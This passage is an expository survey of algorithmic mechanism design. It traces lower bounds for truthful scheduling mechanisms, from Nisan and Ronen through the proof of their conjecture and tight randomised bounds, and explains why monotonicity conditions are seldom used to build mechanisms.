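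The two ratios are equal when $a = 1/(a-1)$, which makes $a$ the golden ratio, about 1.618. Every deterministic truthful mechanism therefore has a ratio of at least about 2.618 when there are enough machines.

| Year | Lower bound | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2 | Nisan and Ronen |
| 2007 | $1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.41$ | Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali |
| 2007 | $1 + \varphi \approx 2.618$ | Koutsoupias and Vidali |
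| 2020 | 2.755 | Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças |
| 2020 | 3 | Dobzinski and Shaulker |
| 2020 | $1 + \sqrt{n-1}$ | Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács |
| 2023 | $n$ | Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács |

The bound of 2.755 came from placing a small block of other tasks in front of such a chain. Dobzinski and Shaulker used many blocks, each with shorter times than the last, and got bounds arbitrarily close to 3. All of these bounds are constants, so they left open whether some truthful mechanism could keep a constant ratio for any number of machines. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) contains the first bound that grows with the number of machines $n$. Its theorem, which doesn't mention payments, is that no monotone algorithm, however long it runs, has a ratio below $1 + \sqrt{n-1}$.

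For restricted classes of mechanisms, the full bound of $n$ was easier to prove. Ashlagi, Dobzinski and Lavi proved it for mechanisms that treat all machines alike. Nisan and Ronen had already proved it for mechanisms that pay a separate amount for each task. Suppose there are $n^2$ tasks that each take every machine 1 hour. Some machine gets at least $n$ of them and must be paid at least 1 for each. Now suppose its time drops to 0.99 on $n$ of the tasks it got and to nearly zero on all the others. Each of those $n$ tasks earns the owner a profit whatever else the machine does, so the machine works at least $0.99n$ hours, although spreading the $n$ tasks over all the machines would take about 1 hour. This argument fails in general because a mechanism may pay more or less for a combination of tasks than for its parts.

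### The proof of the conjecture

*A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. If one of the two does not get such a task, the other must, which gets around the lemma's restriction to one machine. We can draw each machine as a point and each task as a line between the two machines that can do it. In a star, one machine, the root, shares one task with each of the other machines, the leaves.

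The proof looks for a star on which the root does all the tasks, although the leaves could do one each in a fraction of the time. Such a star is easy to find for VCG. If each leaf needs 1 hour for its task and the root needs 0.99 hours for each, the root does all $n-1$ tasks. Another mechanism may give tasks to the leaves of this star, so the proof has to find a bad star for each mechanism.

Weak monotonicity means that, with everything else fixed, the root gets a task when its time is below some threshold, which can depend on the leaf's time. A mechanism cannot set low thresholds for every machine, because a low threshold for one machine is a high one for its rival. Suppose machine 1 gets a task whenever its time is less than twice machine 2's. If the rival's time is 1 hour, machine 1's threshold is 2 hours and machine 2's is $\tfrac12$ hour, so the average is 1.25 hours. In general, the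 two thresholds are inverse functions of each other. Young's inequality, a classical result about the areas under such functions, implies that over a range of times they average at least the rival's time. Averaging over all pairs of machines then gives a root and a leaf time $z$ for which the root's $n-1$ thresholds add up to nearly $(n-1)z$ or more.

**Boxes.** Each task's threshold is defined with the root's times on the other tasks set to zero. The proof needs the root to keep all its tasks when all its times rise to just below their thresholds at once, which does not always happen. Suppose a root with two leaves receives 1 for doing either task alone and 3 for doing both. If one task takes it no time, it does both as long as the other takes less than 2 hours, because the second task adds 2 to its payment. Both thresholds are therefore 2. But if each task takes 1.9 hours, doing both takes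 3.8 hours and pays only 3, so the root does neither. On a graph of the root's two times, the region where it does both tasks is a rectangle with one corner cut off.

The main technical result, the Box Theorem, shows that if each leaf shares enough parallel tasks with the root, one can choose a task for each leaf so that the region for the resulting star is a full box, with no corner cut off. The extra tasks do not lengthen the best schedule, because one of the two machines that share each task can do it in no time.

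The proof of the theorem is by induction on the number of leaves. If all times are fixed except those for a task and a parallel copy of it, the rule for these two tasks is still weakly monotone. By a known classification, such a rule, apart from some irregularities, either decides the two tasks separately or minimises a weighted sum of costs plus a constant for each outcome, which is the cost version of Roberts' formula. In the first case, replacing the task with its copy gives a box. In the second, the boundaries of the region move in straight lines as the leaf's time changes, so one can slide the cut corner to the edge of the region. There it would also cut a star with one leaf fewer, which the induction hypothesis rules out. The case of two leaves needs a separate argument.

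On a star that is a box, the root works nearly $(n-1)z$ hours, while the leaves could finish the same tasks in about $z$ hours. To bring the root's total to about $nz$ hours, we use an extra task that only the root can do. We raise the root's time for this task from zero to $z$ and lower its other times slightly. By the lemma, the root keeps the whole star, so it now works about $nz$ hours. The best schedule still takes about $z$ hours, because the leaves do the star tasks while the root does the extra one. The ratio is therefore $n$, and VCG is as good as any deterministic truthful mechanism.

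### What randomisation can do

Randomization can beat the bound of 2. Nisan and Ronen's mechanism for two machines flips a coin for each task to decide which machine to favour. The favoured machine gets the task if its time is at most $4/3$ of the other's, and is paid $4/3$ of the other's time. Otherwise the other machine gets the task and is paid $3/4$ of the favoured machine's time. A machine's report affects its payment for a task only by determining whether it gets the task, so reporting truthfully is best however the coins land. If there are two tasks and all times are 1 hour, the same machine gets both tasks half the time, so the expected makespan is 1.5 hours, while the optimum is 1. In the worst case, the expected makespan is $7/4$ times the optimum.

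For $n$ machines, the best known approximation ratios were about $0.837n$ for universally truthful mechanisms and $(n+5)/2$ for mechanisms truthful in expectation. The best lower bound for either kind was $2 - 1/n$, so some randomised mechanism might still have had a constant ratio.

In September 2026, *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* ruled this out for universally truthful mechanisms that draw from a discrete distribution over deterministic mechanisms, proving that their ratio is at least $(3/2 - \sqrt2)(n-1)$, about $0.086(n-1)$. By Yao's principle, it is enough to find a random set of times on which every deterministic truthful mechanism does badly on average. The proof uses a random star and extends the Box Theorem to deterministic mechanisms with any finite ratio. The result does not cover mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, because these need not be mixtures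 of deterministic truthful ones.

Two months later, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) settled the question. It proves that the best ratio of a truthful fractional mechanism, which may split a task among machines, is exactly $(n+1)/2$. The lower bound holds even if the schedule used for comparison must keep tasks whole, so it also applies to every randomised truthful mechanism. A randomised truthful mechanism becomes a truthful fractional one if each machine gets a fraction of each task equal to its probability of getting that task, and receives its expected payment. Each machine's load is then its old expected load, which cannot exceed the expected makespan.

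The mechanism that achieves $(n+1)/2$ is older and simple. It divides each task among the machines in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is a machine's time for the task. A machine's share falls as its reported time rises, so suitable payments exist for each task separately. To see the ratio, compare machine $i$ with machine $s$, which does the task in the best schedule. Machine $i$'s share is at most $t_s^2/(t_i^2 + t_s^2)$, so the hours it spends on the task are at most

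$$\frac{t_i t_s}{t_i^2 + t_s^2}\; t_s \;\le\; \frac{t_s}{2}.$$

Machine $i$ therefore spends at most half the best makespan on the tasks of each of the $n-1$ other machines, and at most the full best makespan on its own. Its total time is at most $1 + (n-1)/2 = (n+1)/2$ times the best makespan.

### Why no truthful mechanism does better

If a mechanism decides each task without looking at the others, a star of tasks gives the matching lower bound. Suppose each task takes 1 hour on either of two machines and the rest cannot do it. The two machines' shares of a task add up to 1, so some machine gets an average share of at least one half against the other $n-1$. Make this machine the root of the star, so that it shares one task with each other machine, and add a 1-hour task that only it can do. The root then works at least $(n-1)/2$ hours on the shared tasks plus 1 hour on its own. The best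 schedule gives each shared task to the other machine and takes 1 hour.

A mechanism that processes all the tasks together could detect the star and give the tasks to the leaves. Anastasiadis and colleagues use three ideas to show that truthfulness prevents this.

**Reservoir tasks.** They add many extra tasks, each of which some machine can do in no time, so the best makespan barely changes. They then average the mechanism over all ways of relabelling parallel tasks and over the numbers of extra tasks. The average is still truthful, because averaging preserves the honesty inequalities. In the limit of ever more extra tasks, it has two useful properties:

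- If exactly one machine can do a task in no time, that machine gets all of it. The task has many identical copies, and any other machine with a fixed share of each would have an enormous load.
- Suppose one of a task's two machines needs no time for it. Changing the task's times does not affect how the mechanism divides the other tasks, as long as at least one of the two still needs no time. An extra task that changes in the opposite direction would restore exactly the same collection of tasks, and one extra task among so many makes almost no difference.

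**Separating two tasks.** This step applies the link between truthfulness and convex utility to both machines at once. A machine's loss is the fall in its utility when its times rise from zero. If the mechanism is truthful, the loss grows with the time for each task at a rate equal to the machine's share of that task.

Take two parallel tasks between machines 1 and 2. Let $t_1, t_2$ be machine 1's times on them and $s_1, s_2$ machine 2's. Let $A$ be machine 1's loss on the two tasks together minus the sum of its losses on each alone, and define $B$ in the same way for machine 2. We want to show that $A = 0$. The reservoir step makes $A$ zero whenever $t_1$ or $t_2$ is zero, and $B$ zero whenever $s_1$ or $s_2$ is zero. The machines' shares of each task add up to 1, so the slopes of their losses do too. This holds for the two tasks together and for each alone, and subtracting gives

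$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial t_h} = -\frac{\partial B}{\partial s_h} \qquad \text{for } h = 1, 2.$$

Multiply both sides by $e^{-\alpha_1 t_1 - \alpha_2 t_2 - \gamma_1 s_1 - \gamma_2 s_2}$, where all the rates are positive, and integrate over all possible times. Integration by parts replaces each slope with a factor, because $A$ and $B$ are zero at the edges. If $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are the weighted integrals of $A$ and $B$, then

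$$\alpha_1 \hat A = -\gamma_1 \hat B, \qquad \alpha_2 \hat A = -\gamma_2 \hat B.$$

With $\alpha_1 = \gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 2$, for example, we get $\hat A = -\hat B$ and $2\hat A = -\hat B$, so both are zero. They are zero for every choice of rates, so $A$ and $B$ are zero almost everywhere. Parallel tasks therefore contribute separately to each machine's loss.

This result does not follow from one machine's incentives alone. In the earlier example, the root receives 1 for either task and 3 for both, and that list of payments is truthful.

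**The star.** Separation holds for parallel tasks, but the root's tasks with different leaves may still affect each other. Suppose the root shares $\ell$ parallel tasks with each leaf, and the star uses one task from each group. Because parallel tasks are interchangeable and contribute separately, raising the root's time on one of them has $1/\ell$ of the effect of raising it on the whole group. The root's loss on the star therefore equals its average loss when each whole group is switched on with probability $1/\ell$. When $\ell$ is large, two groups are rarely on together, so effects between leaves hardly matter. The root does at least a fraction $(1 - 1/\ell)^{n-2}$ of the work it would do if every task were separate. With 10 machines and 100 parallel tasks per leaf, this bound is 92% of 4.5 hours, or about 4.15 hours, and it approaches 4.5 hours as $\ell$ grows.

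As in the deterministic proof, a task that only the root can do adds the last hour. The root's times for the star tasks fall slightly while its time for this task rises to 1 hour, and weak monotonicity ensures that the root's total share of the star tasks does not shrink.

According to the paper's AI methodology statement, the proof came out of extensive discussions with AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6, which helped develop and check it, but the researchers wrote the September preprint without AI assistance.

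Two other papers from November 2026 prove the same lower bound for randomised mechanisms in different ways. In *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measure how a task's division depends on which other tasks are present. They show that any truthful fractional mechanism with a finite ratio can be replaced by a mechanism with almost the same ratio in which no effect involves $n$ or more tasks jointly. They then cut the tasks of a star into tiny pieces and include each piece with a small probability. The root's expected load is a polynomial in this probability of degree at most $n-1$, however small the pieces are, so it cannot change abruptly. Relative to the probability, the best makespan falls quickly from $n$ to nearly 1 as more pieces appear and can run in parallel, while the root's load stays near $(n+1)/2$.

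*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) also gives mechanisms that match the bound. The earlier mechanism with ratio $(n+5)/2$ turned fractional shares into probabilities. Li's mechanisms also use such probabilities but control which tasks a machine can receive together, which limits how far the machine's load can rise above its average. For seven or more machines, the best ratio for truthfulness in expectation is exactly $(n+1)/2$. It is 2 for three machines and about 1.506 for two, and it is still unknown for four, five and six.

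### A mechanism that is truthful for every coin flip

Universally truthful mechanisms can come close to the same bound. The mechanism of Anastasiadis and colleagues, also in the September paper, handles each task separately and considers only machines whose time $t$ is at most twice the fastest. It draws a random number $E$ from an exponential distribution for each of these machines and gives the task to the one with the smallest $E \cdot t^2$. Each machine therefore wins with probability proportional to $1/t^2$, as in the fractional mechanism. For any fixed draws, a machine never loses a task by reporting a lower time, so the mechanism can pay each winner the highest time it could have reported and still won.

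Every machine's expected load is at most $(n+1)/2$ times the best makespan, but the makespan depends on the busiest machine, which may be unlucky. The limit of twice the fastest time keeps any one task from adding too much. The guarantee is

$$\frac{n+1}{2} + 2\sqrt{n \ln n} + 2,$$

which is $n/2$ plus terms that matter less and less as $n$ grows. With 100 machines it is about 95, which is worse than the older guarantee of about 84. With 10,000 machines it is about 5,610, compared with about 8,370.

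| Kind of truthful mechanism | Best possible ratio for $n$ machines |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | $n$ |
| Universally truthful | At least $(n+1)/2$, at most $n/2 + o(n)$ |
| Truthful in expectation | $(n+1)/2$ if $n \ge 7$ |
| Fractional | $(n+1)/2$ |

### Where the bounds do not apply

These are worst-case bounds, and their proofs use very many tasks with carefully chosen times. Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou showed that VCG's ratio grows only like $\log n / \log\log n$ when the times are random and satisfy certain independence and symmetry assumptions. If every time is one of two publicly known values, a deterministic truthful mechanism by Lavi and Swamy has a ratio of 2 for any number of machines.

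The bounds also assume that payments cannot depend on how long the machines actually take. Nisan and Ronen consider a mechanism that pays only after the tasks are done, when the time each one took is known. An owner can still lie about the times and work more slowly than necessary, but cannot finish a task faster than the machine allows. Using the observed times, Nisan and Ronen construct a truthful mechanism that always finds the best schedule, although computing it can take exponential time.

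## Why the conditions are seldom used to design mechanisms

Scheduling researchers have used weak monotonicity to prove what truthful mechanisms cannot do, but few designers have used it or cycle monotonicity to build one. Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2025), in *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design*, write that both conditions have found "quite scant application" in the design of truthful mechanisms for agents with several private values, and they cite two exceptions. When each agent has only one private value, designers use monotonicity routinely. They write an algorithm, check that a winner who bids more still wins, and charge each winner the lowest bid that would still have won.

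### Too many reports to check

Cycle monotonicity constrains every finite cycle of an agent's reports, and Ashlagi and colleagues call it considerably harder to work with than weak monotonicity, which constrains only pairs of reports. If there are 30 tasks and each takes a machine either one hour or two, the machine has more than a billion possible reports and could receive any of more than a billion sets of tasks.

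The large number of cases to check is only part of the explanation, because a proof can cover all reports at once. On convex domains it is also enough to compare pairs of reports, but Lavi and Swamy observe in *Truthful Mechanism Design for Multi-Dimensional Scheduling via Cycle Monotonicity* that this pairwise condition has also found little use in multi-dimensional problems. When an agent reports one number, a designer only has to check what happens when it rises. When an agent reports many, two reports can differ in all of them, and the algorithm may reach its two answers in completely different ways.

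### A sensible algorithm that fails

Ordinary algorithms often violate weak monotonicity. For example, a greedy scheduler might take tasks A and B in order and give each to the machine that would finish it sooner, counting the work that machine already has. Machine 2 needs 10 hours for A and 9 for B.

| Machine 1's hours for (A, B) | Who gets A | Who gets B |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 9) | Machine 2, finishing at 10 instead of 11 | Machine 1, finishing at 9 instead of 19 |
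| (9, 2) | Machine 1, finishing at 9 instead of 10 | Machine 2, finishing at 9 instead of 11 |

Machine 1 has become 2 hours faster at A and 7 hours faster at B, but the rule now gives it A instead of B. When its times are (11, 9), the owner must receive at most 2 more for A than for B, or it would claim (9, 2). When they are (9, 2), the owner must receive at least 7 more for A, or it would claim (11, 9). No payments satisfy both conditions.

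Both of the greedy scheduler's schedules are the fastest possible. It balances the machines' loads, so a machine that is busy with A is a bad place for B, however quickly it could do B alone. Giving machine 1 task B in the second case would remove this conflict, but it would lengthen the schedule, and the new choice would also have to be consistent with the choices at every other report.

### Lotteries and the affine form

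Randomised algorithms are also difficult because weak monotonicity is not enough for truthfulness in expectation when a rule can use infinitely many lotteries, even on a convex domain. Such rules arise when a designer solves a version of the scheduling problem in which machines can share a task, then treats the shares as probabilities. If a single task takes machine 1 $t_1$ hours and machine 2 $t_2$ hours, the fastest schedule gives machine 1 the share $t_2/(t_1+t_2)$, which can take infinitely many values as the reports vary. With many tasks, the designer must also check that changes in utility add up to zero around every loop of reports. Universally truthful mechanisms avoid this difficulty when there are finitely many alternatives, because the designer can check each of the deterministic rules they draw from separately.

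*Convex Choice* makes the "provocative suggestion" that, if lotteries matter, design problems with several private numbers may be tractable only when preferences are affine, meaning that an agent's value for each outcome is a weighted sum of the agent's private numbers plus a constant. The paper studies preferences for which the agents who choose any given option from a menu always form a convex set, so that checking small lies along straight lines is enough. It proves that if this also holds for menus of lotteries, under some regularity conditions, either one number determines each agent's preferences or the preferences are affine.

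Lotteries can break the property. Suppose a buyer with private numbers $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ values amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ of two goods at $(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2)^2$. Between two certain offers, the buyer prefers the one with the larger $a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2$, so the buyers who prefer either offer form a convex set. Now suppose the choice is between 0.55 units of each good and a coin flip that gives one whole unit of either good 1 or good 2. Buyers $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ value the coin flip at 0.5 and the certain offer at about 0.3, so they prefer the coin flip. Buyer $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, halfway between them, also values the certain offer at about 0.3 but values the coin flip at only 0.25, so the buyers who prefer the coin flip do not form a convex set.

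This result does not explain why the conditions have so few applications, because designers rarely use them even in the standard models of auctions and scheduling, where the affine form holds automatically. In those models an agent reports a value for every alternative and values a lottery at a weighted average of those numbers. The suggestion matters more when a few numbers, such as the coordinates of a home, stand for a complicated list of values. It also concerns which problems are easy to analyse. VCG and fixed price lists remain truthful for any quasi-linear preferences.

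### Payments that exist but do not fit

A rule that satisfies cycle monotonicity has truthful payments, but the designer still has to compute them. The shortest-path formula uses a graph with a node for every set of tasks a machine could receive, so the number of nodes doubles with each additional task.

*Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) shows how to avoid this computation if values are never negative and every scaled-down version of an agent's possible values is also possible. An honest agent's expected utility is the average value it would get if the mechanism multiplied its report by a random number between 0 and 1. The mechanism estimates this average by occasionally scaling down the report in this way.

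1. For each agent, leave the report unchanged with probability $1-\delta$, and otherwise multiply every value in it by a random factor below 1.
2. Run the allocation rule once on the resulting reports.
3. Charge an agent whose report did not shrink its full reported value for the outcome. Pay an agent whose report did shrink $1/\delta - 1$ times its reported value for the outcome.

These random payments average out to what truthfulness requires, and with $n$ agents the mechanism keeps the original rule's choice with probability at least $1 - n\delta$. Suppose $\delta = 0.01$ and an agent would get an outcome worth 10 however much its report shrank. It pays 10 with probability 0.99 and receives 990 with probability 0.01, so its average payment is zero, as it should be for an agent who gets the same outcome at every scale.

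Computing payments is therefore not a general obstacle, but limiting them can be, since few buyers could risk paying 990 for something worth 10. Neogi and colleagues study buyers with a fixed budget, and one of their examples shows that a monotone rule can require payments above that budget. Suppose a buyer has a budget of 100, and one seller owns 100 items that are each worth 1 to the buyer. The seller's cost per item is either 100 or 1. The buyer would like to buy one item for 100 if the cost is 100, and all 100 items if the cost is 1.

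This rule is monotone, but a seller with a cost of 1 per item could claim a cost of 100 and make a profit of 99 on one item. To prevent this, the buyer would have to pay at least 199 for all 100 items. With a budget of 100, a deterministic truthful mechanism that buys an item when the cost is 100 can buy at most one when the cost is 1.

### Optimising over a shorter list

By Roberts' theorem, only affine maximisers can be made truthful on the unrestricted domain. *Truthful allocation in graphs and hypergraphs* (2021) describes VCG and affine maximisers as the only general positive result for agents with several private values. But finding the exact maximum may take too long, and VCG payments generally don't make an algorithm truthful if it only approximates the maximum.

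Designers often solve this problem by shortening the list of alternatives until they can find the exact maximum. Such a mechanism is called maximal-in-range. In the earlier VCG example, agent 1 values $(x, y, z)$ at $(10, 6, 0)$ and agent 2 values them at $(0, 5, 8)$. Suppose the designer removes $y$ before anybody reports. The totals for $x$ and $z$ are 10 and 8, so the mechanism chooses $x$ and agent 1 pays 8. No false report can lead to $y$, as it could with the fast algorithm in that example, so the usual proof that VCG is truthful applies to the remaining alternatives. The total value is 10, compared with 11 if the mechanism could choose $y$.

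In an auction, the list could contain only the allocations that give every item to one bidder and those that give each bidder at most one item. A computer can quickly find the best allocation of each kind. If no bidder values a bundle at more than the sum of the values of its parts, the better of the two is guaranteed to achieve a fraction proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ of the highest possible total value, where $m$ is the number of items.

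The list can also consist of lotteries. The mechanism then chooses the lottery with the highest expected total value and is truthful in expectation. Lavi and Swamy had earlier found a general way to build such lists. A linear program can often find the best allocation quickly if bidders may receive fractions of items. If an algorithm is known to always achieve at least $1/c$ of that fractional maximum with whole items, the designer can divide every fraction by $c$ and write the result as a lottery over allocations of whole items. Each lottery's expected total value is $1/c$ of the corresponding fractional total, so the best fractional allocation gives the best lottery on the list.

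A restriction such as a budget has to be part of the optimisation. Suppose a buyer needs one of two items, A worth 12 or B worth 9, and has a budget of 10. One seller owns both, with a cost of 1 for A and 2 for B. A version of VCG chooses the item with the largest value minus reported cost and pays the seller that item's value. If the seller is honest, it chooses A at a price of 12, and if the buyer then cancels the purchase for exceeding the budget, the seller gets nothing. By claiming that A costs 6, the seller can get B chosen instead and sell it for 9, a profit of 7. If the buyer excludes A from the start, the seller can report honestly and still sell B for 9.

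Neogi and colleagues use the same idea. An earlier method for sellers with one item each ran a VCG calculation and then dropped purchases to meet the budget. With that method, sellers with several items could lie to change which of their items the calculation selected. Neogi and colleagues instead limit the total value of the sets the calculation can select, which keeps payments within the budget.

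### Starting from prices

Designers can also begin with prices. A posted-price mechanism might approach bidders in a fixed order and let each buy whatever they like from the remaining items at prices set beforehand. Bidders cannot change the prices they face, so reporting truthfully is optimal whatever their preferences. To set good prices without a forecast of demand, the designer can pick half of the bidders at random, use their reports to estimate demand, and sell only to the others.

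The prices can also depend on the other agents' reports, as in the triage auctions, if the designer ensures that the agents never jointly choose more than is available. The monotonicity conditions help a designer who has an allocation rule and wants to know whether suitable prices exist. A designer who starts with prices already has a truthful mechanism and can concentrate on how good the resulting allocation is, so the conditions are most useful when nobody can guess the prices.

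### Tasks with two possible times

Lavi and Swamy start from the allocation rule in their work on scheduling. A machine takes either a short time $L_j$ or a long time $H_j$ to do task $j$. Both times are public, but only the machine's owner knows which tasks are short on it. This domain is not convex, so they check cycle monotonicity directly.

They first allow machines to share tasks. With $m$ machines, a rule is cycle monotone if it gives each machine at least $1/m$ of every task that is short on it and at most $1/m$ of every task that is long on it. Around any cycle of one machine's reports, each task becomes short as often as it becomes long. Each time it becomes short, the cycle's length grows by at least $(H_j - L_j)/m$, and each time it becomes long, the length falls by at most $(H_j - L_j)/m$, so the total cannot be negative.

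Splitting tasks across machines can make any schedule meet this condition. Suppose there are four machines, and a task is short on machines 1 and 2 and long on machines 3 and 4. If the original schedule gives the task to machine 1, the new one moves a quarter of it to machine 2 and leaves the rest on machine 1. If the original schedule gives it to machine 3, each machine gets a quarter. A machine's new load is at most its old load plus $1/m$ of the other machines' loads, so the makespan at most doubles.

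Random rounding then assigns each whole task to one machine, with probabilities equal to the shares. This adds at most about one task to any machine's load. If the original algorithm's makespan is at most $c$ times the best possible, the new mechanism is truthful in expectation and its makespan is at most $3c$ times the best. Starting from an optimal fractional schedule gives a ratio of 3. Lavi and Swamy thought it unlikely that anyone could prove truthfulness for an arbitrary algorithm by finding prices, and they left open whether some version has payments that can be computed quickly.

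A simple formula does work, however. It pays each machine its reported time for the work it gets, minus $1/m$ of its reported time for all the tasks, plus a constant. If an owner claims that a short task is long, the second term costs the owner $(H_j - L_j)/m$, and the first earns the owner at most that much, because the machine then gets at most $1/m$ of the task. Claiming that a long task is short fails for the same reason. The random rounding keeps each machine's expected time unchanged, so the same payments work on average.

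If all tasks have the same short time $L$ and the same long time $H$, Lavi and Swamy give a deterministic mechanism with a ratio of 2:

1. Find a load limit large enough for all the tasks to fit, at least if machines could share the long ones.
2. Place as many tasks as possible on machines where they are short without exceeding the limit. This is a maximum-flow problem, which computers solve quickly.
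3. Give each remaining task to the machine with the lowest load.

In step 2, the mechanism must choose a balanced placement, so that capping every machine's load at a lower limit would still leave as many short placements as that limit allows.

The proof that this rule is cycle monotone is simplest if the limit stays fixed. Let $N(p)$ be the largest number of tasks that can be placed where they are short when one machine reports $p$. Take the schedule for another report $q$ and look at it as if the report were $p$. Some of the machine's short tasks become long, and some long ones become short. The result is still a possible placement for $p$, so

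$$N(p) \;\ge\; N(q) - (\text{tasks that become long}) + (\text{tasks that become short}).$$

When we add these inequalities around a cycle, the values of $N$ cancel, leaving cycle monotonicity. In general the limit changes with the report, but Lavi and Swamy show that the same inequality holds with $N$ measured at a single limit that the machine cannot influence.

The proof also gives the payments, which make the owner's utility equal to $(H-L)\,N(p)$ plus a constant. Lavi and Swamy remark that nobody could easily have "conjured up" these payments in advance.

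No deterministic truthful mechanism can always find the best schedule, even when every task takes one of only two possible times. Suppose there are two machines and seven tasks. On either machine, five of the tasks take 2 hours each and the other two take 5 hours each. The best schedule gives the five short tasks to one machine and the two long ones to the other, for a makespan of 10, and the next best takes 11. Now suppose the machine with the long tasks reports 2 hours for each of them and 5 hours for each of the other tasks. In the best schedule it keeps its two tasks and takes one more, for a makespan of 9, and the next best takes 10. This violates weak monotonicity, because the machine gains a task on which it became slower, and the other tasks don't affect the pairwise test since their allocation is unchanged. The mechanism must therefore choose a worse schedule in at least one of the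 two cases, so its approximation ratio is at least 1.1.

*On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (2018) extends cycle monotonicity to a stronger requirement, under which the worst outcome of telling the truth must be at least as good as the best outcome of lying. The extension lets the designer concentrate on the allocation algorithm, as in the scheduling work, and gives tight bounds for machines that differ only in speed.

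### Advertisements with unknown click rates

The other exception Neogi and colleagues cite is the auction for which Babaioff and colleagues needed their random payments. Each advertiser has several ads and a different private value for a click on each. A search engine shows one ad per round, and nobody knows in advance how often people will click on each ad.

When an ad's click rate is unknown, the usual tools for designing truthful mechanisms do not work. The search engine cannot run VCG because the total value of showing an ad depends on its click rate. Advertisers cannot choose sensibly from a price list of displays, and the engine cannot promise a fixed number of clicks. If the engine chooses from a fixed list of display plans that does not depend on the click rates, it does no better in the worst case than showing ads at random.

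Honesty can also be optimal for every possible pattern of clicks only if the rule ignores the bids. Suppose there is one advertiser, the engine always shows some ad, and round 5 is the first round in which the bids matter. Then there are two reports where the second bids more for every ad but makes the engine less likely to show some ad $a$ in round 5. Suppose also that people would click only on $a$ in round 5 and on nothing afterwards. The second report then gives a click on $a$ a higher value but makes one less likely, which violates weak monotonicity.

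Babaioff and colleagues therefore require honest bidding to be optimal on average over the clicks, whatever the click rates are. Values are at most 1. Their rule begins by showing random ads. In each later round, it shows an ad with probability equal to the ad's bid times the share of the early rounds in which people clicked on it. With the remaining probability, it shows a random ad.

Suppose there are three ads, two of which belong to one advertiser, and showing them is worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on average. In the later rounds, the rule chooses them based on their bids with average probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and shows a random ad the other half of the time. Its average value is 0.58 per round, compared with 0.5 for random ads and 0.9 for always showing the best one.

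The rule that achieves this modest gain has a proof of cycle monotonicity, which gives a price for every combination of expected clicks. Such prices exist because a small rise in the bid for ad 1 reduces the expected clicks on ad 2 by exactly as much as an equal rise in the bid for ad 2 reduces the expected clicks on ad 1. Babaioff and colleagues found that the proof failed for several rules that performed better.

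### Matching agents to reports

A designer can also repair an allocation rule that is not cycle monotone. In the original three-valuation example, the rule failed because reassigning the alternatives among the valuations raised the total value from 135 to 140. If the designer chooses the assignment with the highest total, no reassignment can raise it.

| Valuation | $a_1$ at 0 | $a_2$ at 50 | $a_3$ at 75 |
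|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1 = (0, 55, 70)$ | 0 | **5** | −5 |
| $V_2 = (0, 60, 85)$ | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| $V_3 = (0, 40, 75)$ | **0** | −10 | 0 |

The prices are the VCG prices for matching people to alternatives, and the table shows values minus prices. Everyone now gets an alternative that maximizes that difference for them.

Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian turned this idea into a general reduction, which *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) develops further. It starts with any algorithm for choosing an outcome and a known probability distribution for each agent's valuation. For each agent, the mechanism does the following:

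1. Draw a group of random valuations from the agent's distribution, called replicas, and add the agent's own report to them.
2. Draw an equally large group, called surrogates, from the same distribution.
3. Calculate how much each replica would value, on average, what the algorithm gives to an agent who reports each surrogate.
4. Match replicas to surrogates so that the total of these values is as large as possible, and charge the agent the VCG price for its surrogate.
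5. Run the algorithm with the agent's surrogate in place of its report.

The agent faces a VCG auction in which the goods are surrogates, so reporting honestly is its best choice. Its honest report comes from the same distribution as the replicas, so it is equally likely to match with any surrogate. The matched surrogate therefore has the same distribution as an honest report, and replacing the report with it does not affect the other agents on average.

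The guarantee is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness because honesty is best only on average, and only if the others are honest and the distributions are correct. Step 3 also needs exact averages, but a designer usually has only samples from runs of the algorithm. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* gives a version that works with samples and keeps honesty exactly optimal.

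*An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (2019) and *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (2020) apply such matchings to mechanisms in which an agent can gain a little on average by lying. Both papers subtract a slightly discounted version of the original payment from the value of each surrogate, and the agent pays that discounted amount plus the price in the matching. This removes the gain from lying and preserves most of the revenue.

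### Searching for revenue

Every choice of weights and bonuses in Roberts' formula gives a truthful auction, so a seller can search for the choice that earns the most revenue without checking incentive constraints.

With one buyer, the bonuses act as a price list. Suppose the seller has two items, and the buyer's values for them are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the seller earns 0.5 by pricing each item at 0.5, and about 0.549 by using bonuses of −0.667 for either item alone and −0.862 for the pair, which discount the second item.

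With more bidders, the seller can draw sample valuations, calculate the revenue for each and adjust the weights and bonuses to raise the average revenue. Each calculation requires finding the best allocation once with all the bidders and once with each bidder left out. Three bidders and ten items allow more than a million allocations if items can stay unsold. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained neural networks to choose the weights and bonuses together with a short list of lotteries. Revenue jumps when a small adjustment changes the winning lottery, so the training uses a smooth approximation of the maximum. The finished auction uses the exact maximum over a fixed list, so it is truthful in expectation even if the training went badly.

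This approach cannot always find the best auction, even for one item, because Myerson's revenue-maximising auction is not always an affine maximiser.
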